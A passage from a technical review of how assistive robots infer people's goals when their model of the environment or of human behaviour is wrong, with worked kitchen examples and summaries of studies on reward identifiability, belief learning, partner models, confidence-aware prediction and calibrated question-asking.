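Inverse planning uses the dynamics to work out how well each action serves each goal, so a robot that doesn't know the kitchen has changed can misread the person. Suppose crates now block the right-hand passage at the junction, and the person knows this but the robot does not. The person can still reach the plate shelf by a route that starts on the left. A step left still leaves four steps to the shelf, but a step right now leaves six, because the person would have to walk back past the junction and go round.

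Now a step to the right adds two steps to the journey, whichever goal the person has. With *β* = 1, the person steps left with probability 0.88 whether they are heading for the shelf or the pot. The step therefore carries no information about the goal, and the correct belief in the pot stays at 0.50. The robot still assumes that the passage is open, so it raises its belief to 0.88 and fetches the onion. It expects a reward of 7.6, but fetching the onion earns 0 on average, and washing the bowl would have earned 4.

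Watching for longer makes this worse. If both routes continue in the same direction for another step, the robot's belief rises to 0.98 while the correct belief is still 0.50. The robot would do better to ignore the person and always wash the bowl, which earns 4 on average. People step left 88% of the time whatever they want, so a robot that watches one step before choosing a job earns about 0.5. With the passage open, watching one step raises the average from 4 to 5.8.

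### Who is wrong about the dynamics

To explain a person's actions, the robot needs to know how the person believes the environment works, because people choose actions by the results they expect, but it needs the real dynamics to plan its own actions. An error about the dynamics therefore has different effects depending on whether the person or the robot makes it.

In the crates example, only the robot is wrong about the passage, and it can allow for this by treating the passage's state as a second unknown. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes an observer that does this, assuming that the person knows the environment perfectly. The observer lists every combination of goal and starting state, then multiplies each combination's weight by the probability of the person's action under that combination. If the robot at the junction gives a blockage a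 probability of 0.5, one step left raises its probability that the pot is the person's goal to 0.64. Fetching the onion is the better job only above 0.70, so the robot washes the bowl. A starting probability of a little over one third for the blockage would be enough to stop the robot from wrongly fetching the onion. As with a library of candidate models, however, this works only if someone has included the blockage among the possible states.

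Suppose the passage is open but the person believes it is blocked, perhaps because it was blocked yesterday. They would then step left whichever goal they had. A robot with a perfect map of the kitchen would still make the same mistake as before, raising its probability that the goal is the pot to 0.88, because it is wrong about what the person believes.

If neither the robot nor the person knows about the crates, the robot at first infers the goal correctly. A person who wants the shelf steps right, and the robot, which shares their false belief, raises its probability for the shelf to 0.88. Its plans may still fail if they depend on the passage. The inference goes wrong when the person finds the crates and turns back. A robot that hasn't seen the crates counts the step back as evidence for the pot, and after one more step to the left, it gives the pot a probability of 0.88, although the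 person is still heading for the shelf. A robot that had seen the crates, and realised that the person had too, would keep its probability for the shelf at 0.88, because anyone in that passage would have to turn back.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle both

The kitchen provides a small example of two explanations that fit the same behaviour.

| Person's goal | Right-hand passage | Value of stepping left | Value of stepping right | Probability of stepping left |
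|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pot | Open | −3 | −5 | 0.88 |
| Shelf | Blocked | −5 | −7 | 0.88 |

A robot that knows neither the person's goal nor the state of the passage cannot tell these explanations apart, no matter how many times it sees this person step left at the junction. It can distinguish them once the person arrives, but by then it can do little to help.

The problem is worse when the robot has no list of goals and must estimate a whole reward function. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain why in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by counting unknowns. In a world with 10 states and two actions, 10 numbers describe the person's behaviour, namely the probability of the first action in each state. A reward for every state and action takes 20 numbers, and the dynamics take another 180. Without further restrictions, many combinations of reward and dynamics fit the same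 10 numbers.

The maximum-entropy version of the noisily rational model fits any behaviour if the reward for each action is the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it. At the junction, stepping left would earn −0.13 and stepping right −2.13, with no reference to pots, shelves or crates. These rewards describe someone who simply likes stepping left. They predict the person's behaviour perfectly in this kitchen but are useless for deciding what to fetch.

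Preferring simple explanations does not reliably remove the ambiguity. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) discusses a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann about learners that estimate a reward and a partner model together from the same behaviour. If such a learner selects for the simplest pair overall, some degenerate pairs will always score as well as the true one.

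Inferring either the dynamics or the rewards is much easier when the other is known. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which the researchers could reasonably assume a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could then estimate how each server thought the direction of a serve affected the chance of winning. Conversely, a researcher who knows the dynamics, the discounting and the reward for one action in every state can calculate all the other rewards. If the assumed reward for that action is wrong, the model will still fit the observed behaviour perfectly but may mispredict what people do when the environment changes.

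Without such a fixed point, even perfect knowledge of the dynamics leaves some ambiguity. The same behaviour fits any reward of the form

*R′*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + *γ* Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *h*(*s′*) − *h*(*s*)

where *γ* is the discount on later rewards and *h* can be any function that gives each state a number. Researchers call this change *potential shaping*. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes that no amount of data removes it when rewards can depend on both states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that behaviour also reveals nothing about rewards in situations that never occur.

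Shaping leaves the person's best route unchanged under the original dynamics, but it can change that route when the dynamics change. Suppose *h* is 5 in the left-hand passage and 0 elsewhere, and there is no discounting. The shaped reward adds 5 when the person steps into the passage and subtracts 5 when they leave, so their best route is the same as before. Now suppose a barrier blocks the passage, so that a person who tries to step left stays at the junction. The shaped reward still adds 5 for every attempt, but the person never enters the passage, so the 5 is never subtracted. A planner using this reward would predict that the person will walk into the barrier repeatedly.

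A learned reward can also reflect facts about the world that the model leaves out, as *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) warns in a review of research on how people choose routes and activities. If a robot's model cannot represent crates, the robot may infer that people avoid the right-hand passage because they dislike it. It would then expect them to keep avoiding the passage after someone had moved the crates.

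### How far a wrong model can distort the reward

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Skalse and Abate studied learners whose assumptions differ from the process that produced the behaviour. They asked whether the reward such a learner infers from unlimited data must agree with the true one. The two rewards pass a weak test if they make the same policies best, and a strict test if they rank every possible policy in the same order.

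| Learner's assumption about the person | Errors that pass the weak test | Errors that pass the strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Always acts optimally | None | None |
| Is noisily rational | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong *β* |
| Maximises causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

The noisily rational model is therefore fairly robust to wrong assumptions about how people make mistakes. With unlimited data, a wrong *β* only multiplies the learned reward by a constant. In the earlier calculations, *β* strongly affected the robot's belief because the robot had to act after only one or two steps.

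None of these models is robust to wrong dynamics or a wrong discount rate, even under the weak test. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate's next paper, proved that even a small error in the dynamics can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. They had previously presumed that such an error would do little harm. The paper measures the distance between two rewards from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Almost all pairs of rewards are about 0.5 apart. If the assumed dynamics differ from the real ones at all, none of the standard models can guarantee that the inferred reward is less than 0.5 from the true one.

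Behaviour depends on the average reward of an action, and very different rewards can have the same average. Suppose an action has a rare outcome with a 1% chance under the robot's model but a 2% chance in reality. If the reward is −1,000 for the usual outcome and 99,000 for the rare one, the average is 0 under the robot's model and 1,000 in reality. Scaling up both rewards would widen this gap without limit.

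Skalse and Abate also give an example in which two rewards become opposites. A person moves around a grid with a slippery floor. Choosing "right" moves them straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. The following rewards behave like the pair in their example.

| Movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
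| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, choosing "right" earns an average of 1 under both rewards, and choosing "left" earns −1, so people choose "right" whichever reward they have. On a dry floor there are no diagonal moves, and a person with reward B would want to go left. A robot that wrongly models the floor as dry observes someone choosing "right" and infers that moving straight right is good, but it is bad if the person has reward B.

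These are worst-case results, and few people have preferences like reward B. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their negative results may not hold if the learner can rule out such rewards in advance without also ruling out the true one. The kitchen robot has a short list of ordinary goals, and in its case the harm does depend on the size of the error. In the next table, an obstacle that the robot doesn't know about in the right-hand passage adds zero to four steps to that route. After one step left, the robot always assigns the pot a probability of 0.88 and fetches the onion.

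| Extra steps on the right-hand route | Correct belief in the pot | True value of fetching the onion | Better job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 7.6 | Fetch the onion |
| 1 | 0.77 | 5.3 | Fetch the onion |
| 2 | 0.64 | 2.8 | Wash the bowl |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.9 | Wash the bowl |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0 | Wash the bowl |

An error of one step causes no loss, since the robot still picks the right job. Larger errors cause a loss of up to 4. The theorem shows that a developer who wants a guarantee must supply restrictions on the reward as well as a nearly correct model, not that inference with slightly wrong dynamics usually fails. The same applies to dynamics that a robot has learned from data, which will always contain some error.

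There is some evidence that restrictions help. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment by Fu, Luo and Levine with a simulated four-legged ant. One method learned a reward in a form designed to separate the ant's goal from the effects of its body. When the researchers disabled two legs, an ant using this reward learned to crawl, while one trained by a standard imitation method failed completely. The reward-learning method's guarantee holds only if the dynamics are predictable and the reward depends only on the state. Skalse and Abate also point to an algorithm by Viano and colleagues (2021) meant to reduce the effect of wrong dynamics.

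### Learning what a person believes about the dynamics

A robot can use tasks with known goals to separate what people want from what they expect to happen. Suppose the robot asks someone to fetch a plate and they step left. Someone who believed the right-hand passage was open would do this with probability 0.12, and someone who believed it was blocked would do it with probability 0.88. If the robot starts from even odds, it now assigns probability 0.88 to the person believing the passage is blocked, and 0.98 if they step left again on a second trip. The robot applies Bayes' rule as before, but now it knows the goal and infers the person's beliefs about the environment.

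Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, turned this idea into a general method called *inverse soft Q-learning*. They assume that people act almost optimally according to their own beliefs about the dynamics, written *T*. For each training task *i*, the researchers know the reward *R*<sub>*i*</sub> and record what the person does. The values *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> must explain these actions and also follow from the reward and the person's beliefs. The second requirement holds when the following error is zero:

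*δ*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) − Σ<sub>*s′*</sub> *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [ *R*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + *γ* *V*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s′*) ]

*V*<sub>*i*</sub> is the value of the next state, which the method calculates from *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>. The computer adjusts *T* and all the *Q*<sub>*i*</sub> together to minimise

−Σ log *π*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a* | *s*) + (*ρ*/2) Σ *δ*<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*)<sup>2</sup>

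The first sum is small when the observed actions are likely, the second is small when the values are consistent with *T*, and *ρ* sets the balance between them. All the tasks share the same *T*. This is essential because, with a single task, any behaviour could be explained by a person's belief that every action leads straight to the target. Using several tasks with different targets rules out this explanation.

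The researchers first tested the method on simulated people with known false beliefs. In a grid of 49 squares, some simulated people had the four direction buttons mixed up. The method recovered their beliefs more accurately as the number of training tasks grew, but this was harder when the mix-up varied from place to place. In another test, a simulated person had to steer an object to a target but did not realise that it would keep moving after they stopped pushing. The object swung back and forth around the target or missed it altogether, and the method correctly identified the belief that caused this.

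In another simulation, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the reward of the person with mixed-up buttons when it assumed that the person understood the real dynamics. It succeeded once the researchers gave it the beliefs their method had learned. Estimating the reward and the beliefs at the same time did better than chance, but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues say their method could in principle work with unknown rewards, but that this usually makes the correct beliefs too hard to learn.

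They then recruited 12 people to play Lunar Lander with nine possible landing sites, each a separate task with a known reward. Each person played 45 rounds alone and 45 with assistance, in varying order. To represent what players might believe about the game's physics, the researchers generated 100 random versions of it, which differed in seven settings such as engine power and game speed. They then estimated how well each version explained the players' actions. The best-fitting version ran more slowly than the real game, so people played as if they underestimated how quickly the craft would fall.

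The assistant used this model to predict where the player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring the craft closest to that result in the real game. It did not need to know the landing site. With its help, players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. They also switched between actions more often, making 84 actions per minute instead of 18.

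This is good evidence that a model of people's beliefs can make an assistant useful, but weaker evidence that the model was right about those beliefs. The craft moved 30% more slowly with assistance, which could make landing easier whatever people believed, and the study did not test an assistant that only slowed the craft down. Reddy and colleagues also suggest that people may understand the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because it takes less effort. The assistant never had to identify the player's goal, and the evidence that learning people's beliefs helps to infer their rewards comes only from simulations.

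The assistant also needs the real dynamics, either given or learned separately. The person's beliefs must stay the same, so the method suits someone who has practised with a machine and still finds it confusing, but not someone who has just discovered the crates.

### Where the missing information could come from

People who think a helper can work without a supplied model have several replies to the identification problem. Each relies on information other than the behaviour the helper is trying to explain.

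The robot could learn the dynamics by exploring. At the junction, it could look down the right-hand passage before choosing a job. Suppose it starts with a probability of one third that the passage is blocked, and the person steps left. Without looking, its best choice is worth about 4. If it looks, it will find the passage blocked 47% of the time and wash the bowl, and otherwise it will fetch the onion, which is worth 7.6. The average is 5.9, so looking is worthwhile if the penalty for looking is less than about 1.9. This assumes that exploring is safe and that the same rules apply to the robot and the person. A robot on wheels may be unable to pass a box that a person would step over. Exploring also doesn't show the robot what the person believes.

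Tasks with known goals can calibrate the helper, as in the Lunar Lander study. The helper may not need to set these tasks, because many goals become obvious once people reach them. Even if the robot doesn't know about the crates, it can see who arrives at the shelf, remember which way they set off, and count how often they stepped left. The counts stay valid only while the kitchen, the goals and people's habits stay the same, and they can't help the robot recognize a goal that nobody has pursued before. The copilot trained by trial and error needed known goals too, because its reward depended on the landing site.

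Asking the person is the most direct solution. If the robot in the blocked kitchen knew the goal, it would earn 10 by fetching the onion for half of the people and 4 by washing the bowl for the rest. That is an average of 7, up to 3 more than it would earn by washing the bowl every time. Asking helps only if the person can answer, the robot understands the answer, and the interruption loses less reward than the answer gains. Knowing the goal doesn't reveal the dynamics, so the robot could still plan a route through the crates. It may do better to ask about the passage, since the answer would help with everyone who comes to the junction later.

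The last reply is to carry over knowledge from similar environments. Watching the same person in two kitchens can help distinguish between explanations that fit their behavior equally well in one. Someone who steps right when the passage is open and left when it is blocked probably wants the shelf, whereas someone who wants the pot steps left in both cases. Rawat and Rust report a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing behavior in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can identify a reward function up to a constant.

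*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which environments to request demonstrations in. The method estimates how much each environment would reveal about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, then requests a demonstration in the most informative one. It was tested with a simulated expert in sets of 100 small mazes, each with three goals of unknown value. A version that chose mazes this way from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as a version that went through the mazes in turn did with 100.

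Villin and colleagues' method often chose mazes in which the expert could not reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the expert wandered at random, which showed that none of the places it could reach was more valuable than the others. A blocked passage can therefore be informative if the learner knows about it. The method assumes that both the learner and the expert know the dynamics of every maze, that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the learner knows how noisy the expert's choices are. More demonstrations in earlier environments will not help if a new environment depends on a part of the reward that none of them revealed.

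### An experiment that could settle the question

None of these studies tests whether a helper can infer real people's private goals when it hasn't been told how the rules have changed. An experiment could test this in a simulated kitchen with human players. Each player would privately choose a dish, and the researchers would sometimes block a passage, blunt the knives or move a job to a different machine. They would also vary who knew about each change: both partners, only the person, only the helper, or neither.

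The comparison should include a robot with the correct model, one with an outdated model, and one that ignores the person's behaviour. Other robots would infer the goal and the dynamics together, explore, calibrate themselves on known tasks, or ask questions. Including a directly trained helper and one that increases the person's empowerment would test whether a robot needs a planner or an inferred goal. The researchers would measure how soon each goal-inferring robot identified the dish, and how much time every robot saved the team after subtracting time spent on exploration, calibration and questions. Some changes should be absent from every robot's list and training data. Otherwise, the test would only show that a robot can choose among possibilities it was given.

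If the robot that inferred everything from ordinary behaviour did nearly as well as the one with the correct model, the mathematical ambiguity would matter little for everyday goals. It might instead do worse than the robot that ignored the person, as in the blocked kitchen, but regain the benefit through exploration, calibration or questions. In that case, developers would not have to supply a complete model, but they would still need some independent source of information about the goals or the dynamics.

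## What do wrong models cost, and how much data do the alternatives need?

Every partner model is wrong to some extent. A developer can use a simple model with strong assumptions, such as that people maximise a reward. Such a model needs little data because its assumptions rule out most kinds of behaviour. Or the developer can train a flexible model, such as a neural network, which can represent almost anything people do but has to learn it from examples. The better choice depends on how much reward a helper loses when the simple model's assumptions are wrong, and how much data the flexible model needs before it outperforms the simple one.

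### A merging task

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) compared the options in a simulation of a three-lane road. A self-driving car starts in the middle lane, and two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes. Another driver follows in the middle or left lane. The car does best by moving into the left lane in front of this driver, who will slow down to make room. If it waits for the driver to pass, it makes less progress. To choose well, the car must predict how the driver would react if it cut in.

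The other driver was a program that planned five steps ahead. It maximised a weighted sum of features, such as making progress, keeping away from other cars and staying in the middle of a lane. The researchers compared three ways for the car to learn:

- The *structured model* assumes that the driver maximises a reward built from these features and knows the car's plan. It learns only the weights, by inverse reinforcement learning. The car then plans for the driver's reactions with the method that Dragan describes.
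- The *black-box predictor* is a neural network that predicts the driver's actions from recent movements and the car's plan. The car uses these predictions to plan in the same way.
- *Model-free learning* trains the car's policy directly, with the PPO method.

They trained the black-box predictor on three kinds of data. The first came from a car driving at constant speed near the other driver. For the second, the car repeatedly drove using its latest predictor, recorded what happened and retrained the predictor. The third added idealised data, recorded while the car followed the plan that would be best if it already knew exactly how the driver behaved. A real car could not collect this idealised data itself, but recordings of people merging around one another might sometimes serve instead.

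The structured model did best from the start. The researchers first trained both models on a driver alone on the road, without any interaction data. After this training, the structured model put some weight on avoiding collisions, so it predicted that the driver would brake for a merging car. The black-box predictor had no data yet on how drivers react to other cars, so the car that used it let the driver pass.

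More data helped the predictor only if it was the right data. When the training data came from a car driving at constant speed, the car influenced the driver only mildly, and the predictor could not extrapolate to a merge. Letting the car collect its own data did not help either, because it never tried to merge in front and so never recorded a driver making room. With the idealised data, the predictor eventually matched the structured model, but it needed about ten times as much data. PPO used several orders of magnitude more and never came close to matching it.

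The human driver was simulated and matched the structured model's assumptions exactly. The researchers also gave both planning methods the vehicle dynamics, while PPO had to learn how to control the car as well as how the driver would react. The gap between PPO and the others therefore reflects more than the value of a partner model. The structured model's early lead also depended on its starting weights. Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that with no initial weight on collisions, and no data in which the car influenced the driver, the model would have been stuck as the predictor was.

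### Eight drivers who break the assumptions

The researchers then altered the simulated driver in eight ways.

| Altered driver | Difference from the assumed driver |
|---|---|
| Obstructed view | Cannot see cars in its blind spots |
| Lane prediction | Swerves away if the car turns even slightly towards its lane |
| Myopic | Plans one step ahead instead of five |
| Uneven distance | Minds a car in its own lane more than one alongside |
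| Bounded controls | Has half the normal limits on accelerating and turning |
| Blind-spot protective | Dislikes having a car in its blind spots |
| Panicking | Drives slowly, and stops if a car is less than two lengths behind |
| Aggressive | Tries to stay in front of the self-driving car |

The structured model again performed better with little data. With enough data, the black-box predictor matched it for most of the drivers but did not surpass it. The researchers expect that in general it would.

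The structured model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down, so the car merged in front, which earned more over the whole drive. With an accurate prediction that the driver would not give way, the planner would have rated merging as a bad choice, because it considered only the next few steps. The wrong prediction happened to compensate for this short planning horizon.

This result is a poor reason to trust the structured model in other tasks, where the two errors could just as easily add up. It also depends on how the researchers scored the drive. A heavier penalty for forcing one's way in front of an unwilling driver might have favoured the accurate predictor.

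Some of the other changes made the task easier because the myopic, panicking and bounded-controls drivers were slower, which left more room for a car trying to merge. The researchers also tested the models trained with the original driver with the altered drivers. With the slower drivers, the structured model earned more than it had with the original driver. The black-box predictor did worse, because the drivers' movements no longer resembled its training data.

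An earlier version of the study used a different task, in which the car approached another driver from behind and tried to get them to move aside. In almost any prediction the driver moved aside, so even bad predictions led to the right plan. Swamy and colleagues replaced the task because it could not show the value of a good partner model.

### Accurate predictions and useful predictions

A wrong prediction reduces a helper's reward only if it changes what the helper does. At the kitchen junction, fetching the onion is the better job when the probability that the person is heading for the pot is above 0.70. Suppose the correct probability is 0.60, so washing the bowl is the right choice. A helper that estimates 0.40 washes the bowl and earns 4. A helper that estimates 0.72 fetches the onion and earns 2 on average, even though its estimate is closer to 0.60.

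Experiments with real people have found a similar gap. In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023), a robot crossed a small room where people were walking. In some trials the people cooperated, in others one person walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot, and in the rest one person suddenly turned back. The robot predicted their paths either with a neural network or by assuming that each person would keep walking at a constant velocity. When the network produced 20 possible futures, its average error with cooperative walkers was 0.26 metres, compared with 0.39 metres for the constant-velocity rule. But the robot was no safer or faster when it used the network.

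A larger study, *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, January 2026), analysed data from 80 people in Michigan and Toulouse. Pairs of participants built block towers at tables around a 3.5-metre square while a robot travelled between the tables. Each pair worked with five versions of the robot, which had the same planner but predicted people's movements differently. The table gives the average distance between the predicted and real positions.

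| How the robot predicted people's movements | Error in Michigan | Error in Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored people altogether | – | – |
| Assumed they would stand still | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
| Assumed constant velocity | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| Neural network trained on recorded pedestrians | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| Joint plan that assumed cooperation | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

The neural network, the most flexible of these methods, was less accurate than the constant-velocity rule at both sites. It had learned from people walking in a street but was tested on people building towers around a robot. The joint planner assumed that people would do their share to avoid collisions. In Michigan, where the robot was small, they did not, and the planner's predictions were worse than assuming that everyone would stand still. In Toulouse, where the robot weighed more than 220 kilograms, people gave way slightly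 more and the planner did much better. The sites differed in other ways too, so the robot's size may not fully explain the difference.

Teams were slightly less productive when prediction error was lower, and people's ratings of workload and discomfort were not significantly related to the error. Teams were more productive with the robot that ignored people than with either the neural network or the joint planner. But participants felt less discomfort with the neural network than with the robot that ignored them, and moved more smoothly with the neural network than with either of the two simple rules.

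Part of the problem is that measuring a prediction's error by its distance from the person's real position ignores the consequences of the error. A robot that underestimates someone's speed may try to cross in front of them and block their way, while one that overestimates it by the same amount may only wait unnecessarily.

These robots predicted movement, not goals, and moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Better predictions might help more if a robot were faster or had to fetch the right tool. Still, the results show that average error alone is not enough to choose a partner model.

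The same is true when the model serves as a practice partner for a directly trained robot. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) built eight models of motorway drivers and six of people handing over an object, fitting most of them to recordings of real people. They trained robot policies with each model, then tested the policies with separately fitted versions of all the models for that task. They also checked whether they could have used common measures of realism to choose the best model to train with.

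No measure reliably picked the best model to train with. One popular measure, Fréchet distance, picked the worst of the six handover models in every configuration. Training with the model used in the test was not always best either. When the other vehicles followed a standard traffic model, policies trained with five different models beat the policy trained with that one. Some of the best training partners were neural-network drivers that crashed far more often than people do. But drivers that accelerated at random were poor partners, so difficulty alone does not explain the benefit. All the tests were in simulation, so they do not show which policy would work best with people. In *AssistanceZero*, too, the simulated player that best predicted people's actions was not the best one to train with.

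### When a wrong partner model leads to a wrong reward

A helper that infers rewards can carry an error from one task to the next, so it matters how much errors in the partner model distort the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

A partner model can be almost right and still lead to a very wrong reward. Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere from 0 to 1, and the best setting depends on their goal. When this person wants the lowest setting, they are strongly drawn to a tiny range of settings around 0.9. The range is so narrow that they still rarely choose a setting within it, and the helper's model is nearly correct everywhere else. But when they do choose 0.9, the helper infers that they want a high setting.

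The example is contrived, because the quirk has to affect exactly the actions that the helper happens to observe. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that rules out such cases. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as the reward changes in one direction, it must not become more likely again as the reward changes further in that direction. The quirk breaks this condition, because the setting of 0.9 becomes less likely as the person's preferred setting falls, then suddenly becomes likely again.

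Formally, the logarithm of each action's probability must form a dome when plotted against the reward's parameters, with a curvature of at least *c*. This must be true of both the person's real behaviour and the assumed model. Then

E[ ‖*θ̃* − *θ*\*‖<sup>2</sup> ] ≤ (2/*c*) × E<sub>*s*</sub>[ *D*<sub>KL</sub>( *π*\*(· | *s*) ‖ *π̃*(· | *s*) ) ]

The left side is the average squared difference between the inferred reward parameters *θ̃* and the true ones *θ*\*. On the right, *π*\* is the person's real policy and *π̃* is the assumed one, both for the true reward. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*<sub>KL</sub>, measures how much the two policies differ, and the formula averages it over the situations the person encounters. If *c* is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.08, and halving the divergence halves this limit.

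The limit can be too loose to be useful. If the person has false beliefs about the dynamics, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

2 |*A*| *R*<sub>max</sub> *Δ* / (1 − *γ*)<sup>2</sup>

where |*A*| is the number of actions, *R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible reward, *γ* is the discount on later rewards and *Δ* is the size of the false belief. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a *γ* of 0.9, this is 1,000 times *Δ*. A false belief of size 0.01 could then produce a divergence of up to 10, which is enormous.

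In experiments, however, small errors in the partner model led to small errors in what was inferred. The researchers simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, people who cared too much about immediate rewards, and pilots in Lunar Lander who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly. In each case, the researchers inferred one unknown number, such as the position of the landing site.

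They also recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander and trained a network to imitate them. The people tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then inferred the landing site with a series of partner models, starting with a nearly perfect pilot and mixing in more and more of the imitating network. Their inferences became steadily more accurate.

This is encouraging, but the researchers improved the partner model by mixing in the policy they were using as the truth. A developer who adds a plausible human bias to a model can't be sure that the change makes it more accurate. The theorem also assumes that the behaviour could identify the reward if the partner model were correct. Skalse and Abate's more pessimistic results allow for a much wider range of rewards. Together, the results suggest that a roughly correct partner model is safest when only a few things about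 the reward are unknown.

### Lowering confidence when the model fits badly

A developer who cannot remove the errors can at least have the helper detect them. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) does this by treating *β*, the rationality setting in the noisily rational model, as a measure of how well the model currently explains the person. If someone walks away from every goal on the list, they may have a good reason that the model leaves out, so the robot should make its predictions less certain.

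The robot keeps a joint belief about *β* and the goal, and updates both by Bayes' rule:

new *b*(*β*, *g*) ∝ P(*a* | *s*, *β*, *g*) × *b*(*β*, *g*)

Suppose the helper in the kitchen corridor considers two values of *β*, 0 and 2, and two goals, the pot and the plate shelf. Each of the four combinations starts with a probability of 0.25. The person steps left and then back to the right. Someone with a *β* of 2 would rarely do this, whichever goal they had, so the probability that *β* is 0 rises from 0.50 to 0.93. The person then steps left again. A helper with *β* fixed at 2 would now assign the pot a probability of 0.98 and fetch the onion. The helper that also updates *β* assigns the pot a probability of only 0.53, so it washes the bowl.

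Adjusting *β* works much like including "something else" on a list of goals, but the helper can also choose intermediate values. Fisac and colleagues used about ten values and gave old evidence less weight over time, so that the robot could regain confidence when the person became predictable again.

The researchers tested the method on 48 recorded walks by 16 people, with a simulated quadrotor flying through the same space. The quadrotor rejected any plan with an estimated collision probability above 1%. The researchers compared this adaptive method with versions that fixed *β* at 0.05 or 10. When the person walked straight to a known goal, all three did about equally well. When the person walked around a coffee spill that the robot didn't know about, the adaptive version usually kept farther from the person and reached its destination sooner. When the person headed for a goal that wasn't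 on the robot's list, the adaptive version kept about the same distance as the others but finished several seconds earlier.

The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated quadrotor, so the comparison tests only how the quadrotor responds to people, although the team also flew a real quadrotor around a person. The early version was also slow to compute predictions for several people at once. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) represent possible futures as many simulated walkers and move them in parallel on a graphics processor, which produces predictions 125 times a second. They demonstrated the method on a real robot moving among several people. It needs no training data, but a developer still has to supply the possible goals.

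Lower confidence protects the helper only when the wrong model fits badly. In the kitchen with crates in the right-hand passage, people go left for either goal, but to a helper that doesn't know about the crates, they seem to be heading straight for the pot. After two steps left, the helper's belief in the pot rises to 0.83, although the correct belief is still 0.50. Its confidence in the wrong model also grows, with the probability that *β* is 2 rising from 0.50 to 0.66.

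### Checking confidence against past results

Comparing earlier guesses with what people really wanted can reveal this kind of error. Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, use such comparisons to decide when a robot should ask for help. Their method starts with any predictor that gives a confidence score *g*(*z*) to each possible intent *z*. It keeps the intents that score at least *λ*, then lists the best robot action *u*\*(*z*) for each of them:

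*S* = { *z* : *g*(*z*) ≥ *λ* }

*T* = { *u*\*(*z*) : *z* is in *S* }

If *T* contains one action, the robot takes it. If *T* contains more than one, the robot asks what the person wants. Suppose *λ* is 0.25 and the scores are 0.45 for soup, 0.35 for stew and 0.20 for salad. Only soup and stew pass, and both need an onion, so the robot fetches one without asking. If the scores were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, salad would pass too. *T* would then contain both fetching an onion and fetching a lettuce, so the robot would ask.

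The developer sets *λ* using *calibration* scenarios in which the true intent is known. For each candidate value of *λ*, the computer counts how often the right action was missing from *T*. Suppose the developer has 400 scenarios and will accept a failure rate of 15%. If the right action is missing 30 times, or 7.5%, the value passes a statistical test. If it is missing 52 times, or 13%, the value fails, because a true rate above 15% could easily give that result by chance. The method can also adjust how sharply the predictor's scores favour the top intent and set a separate limit on how often the robot asks.

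The guarantee takes the form

P( *R*(*λ*) ≤ *α* ) ≥ 1 − *δ*

*R*(*λ*) is the rate at which the right action will be missing in new scenarios, *α* is the rate the developer accepts, and *δ* is the chance that the calibration scenarios were misleading. Lidard and colleagues set *δ* to 0.01. The guarantee applies however bad the predictor is. In the kitchen with crates, calibration would show that the helper's confident guesses about the pot were right only half the time, and would lower *λ* until the shelf also passed, so the helper would ask.

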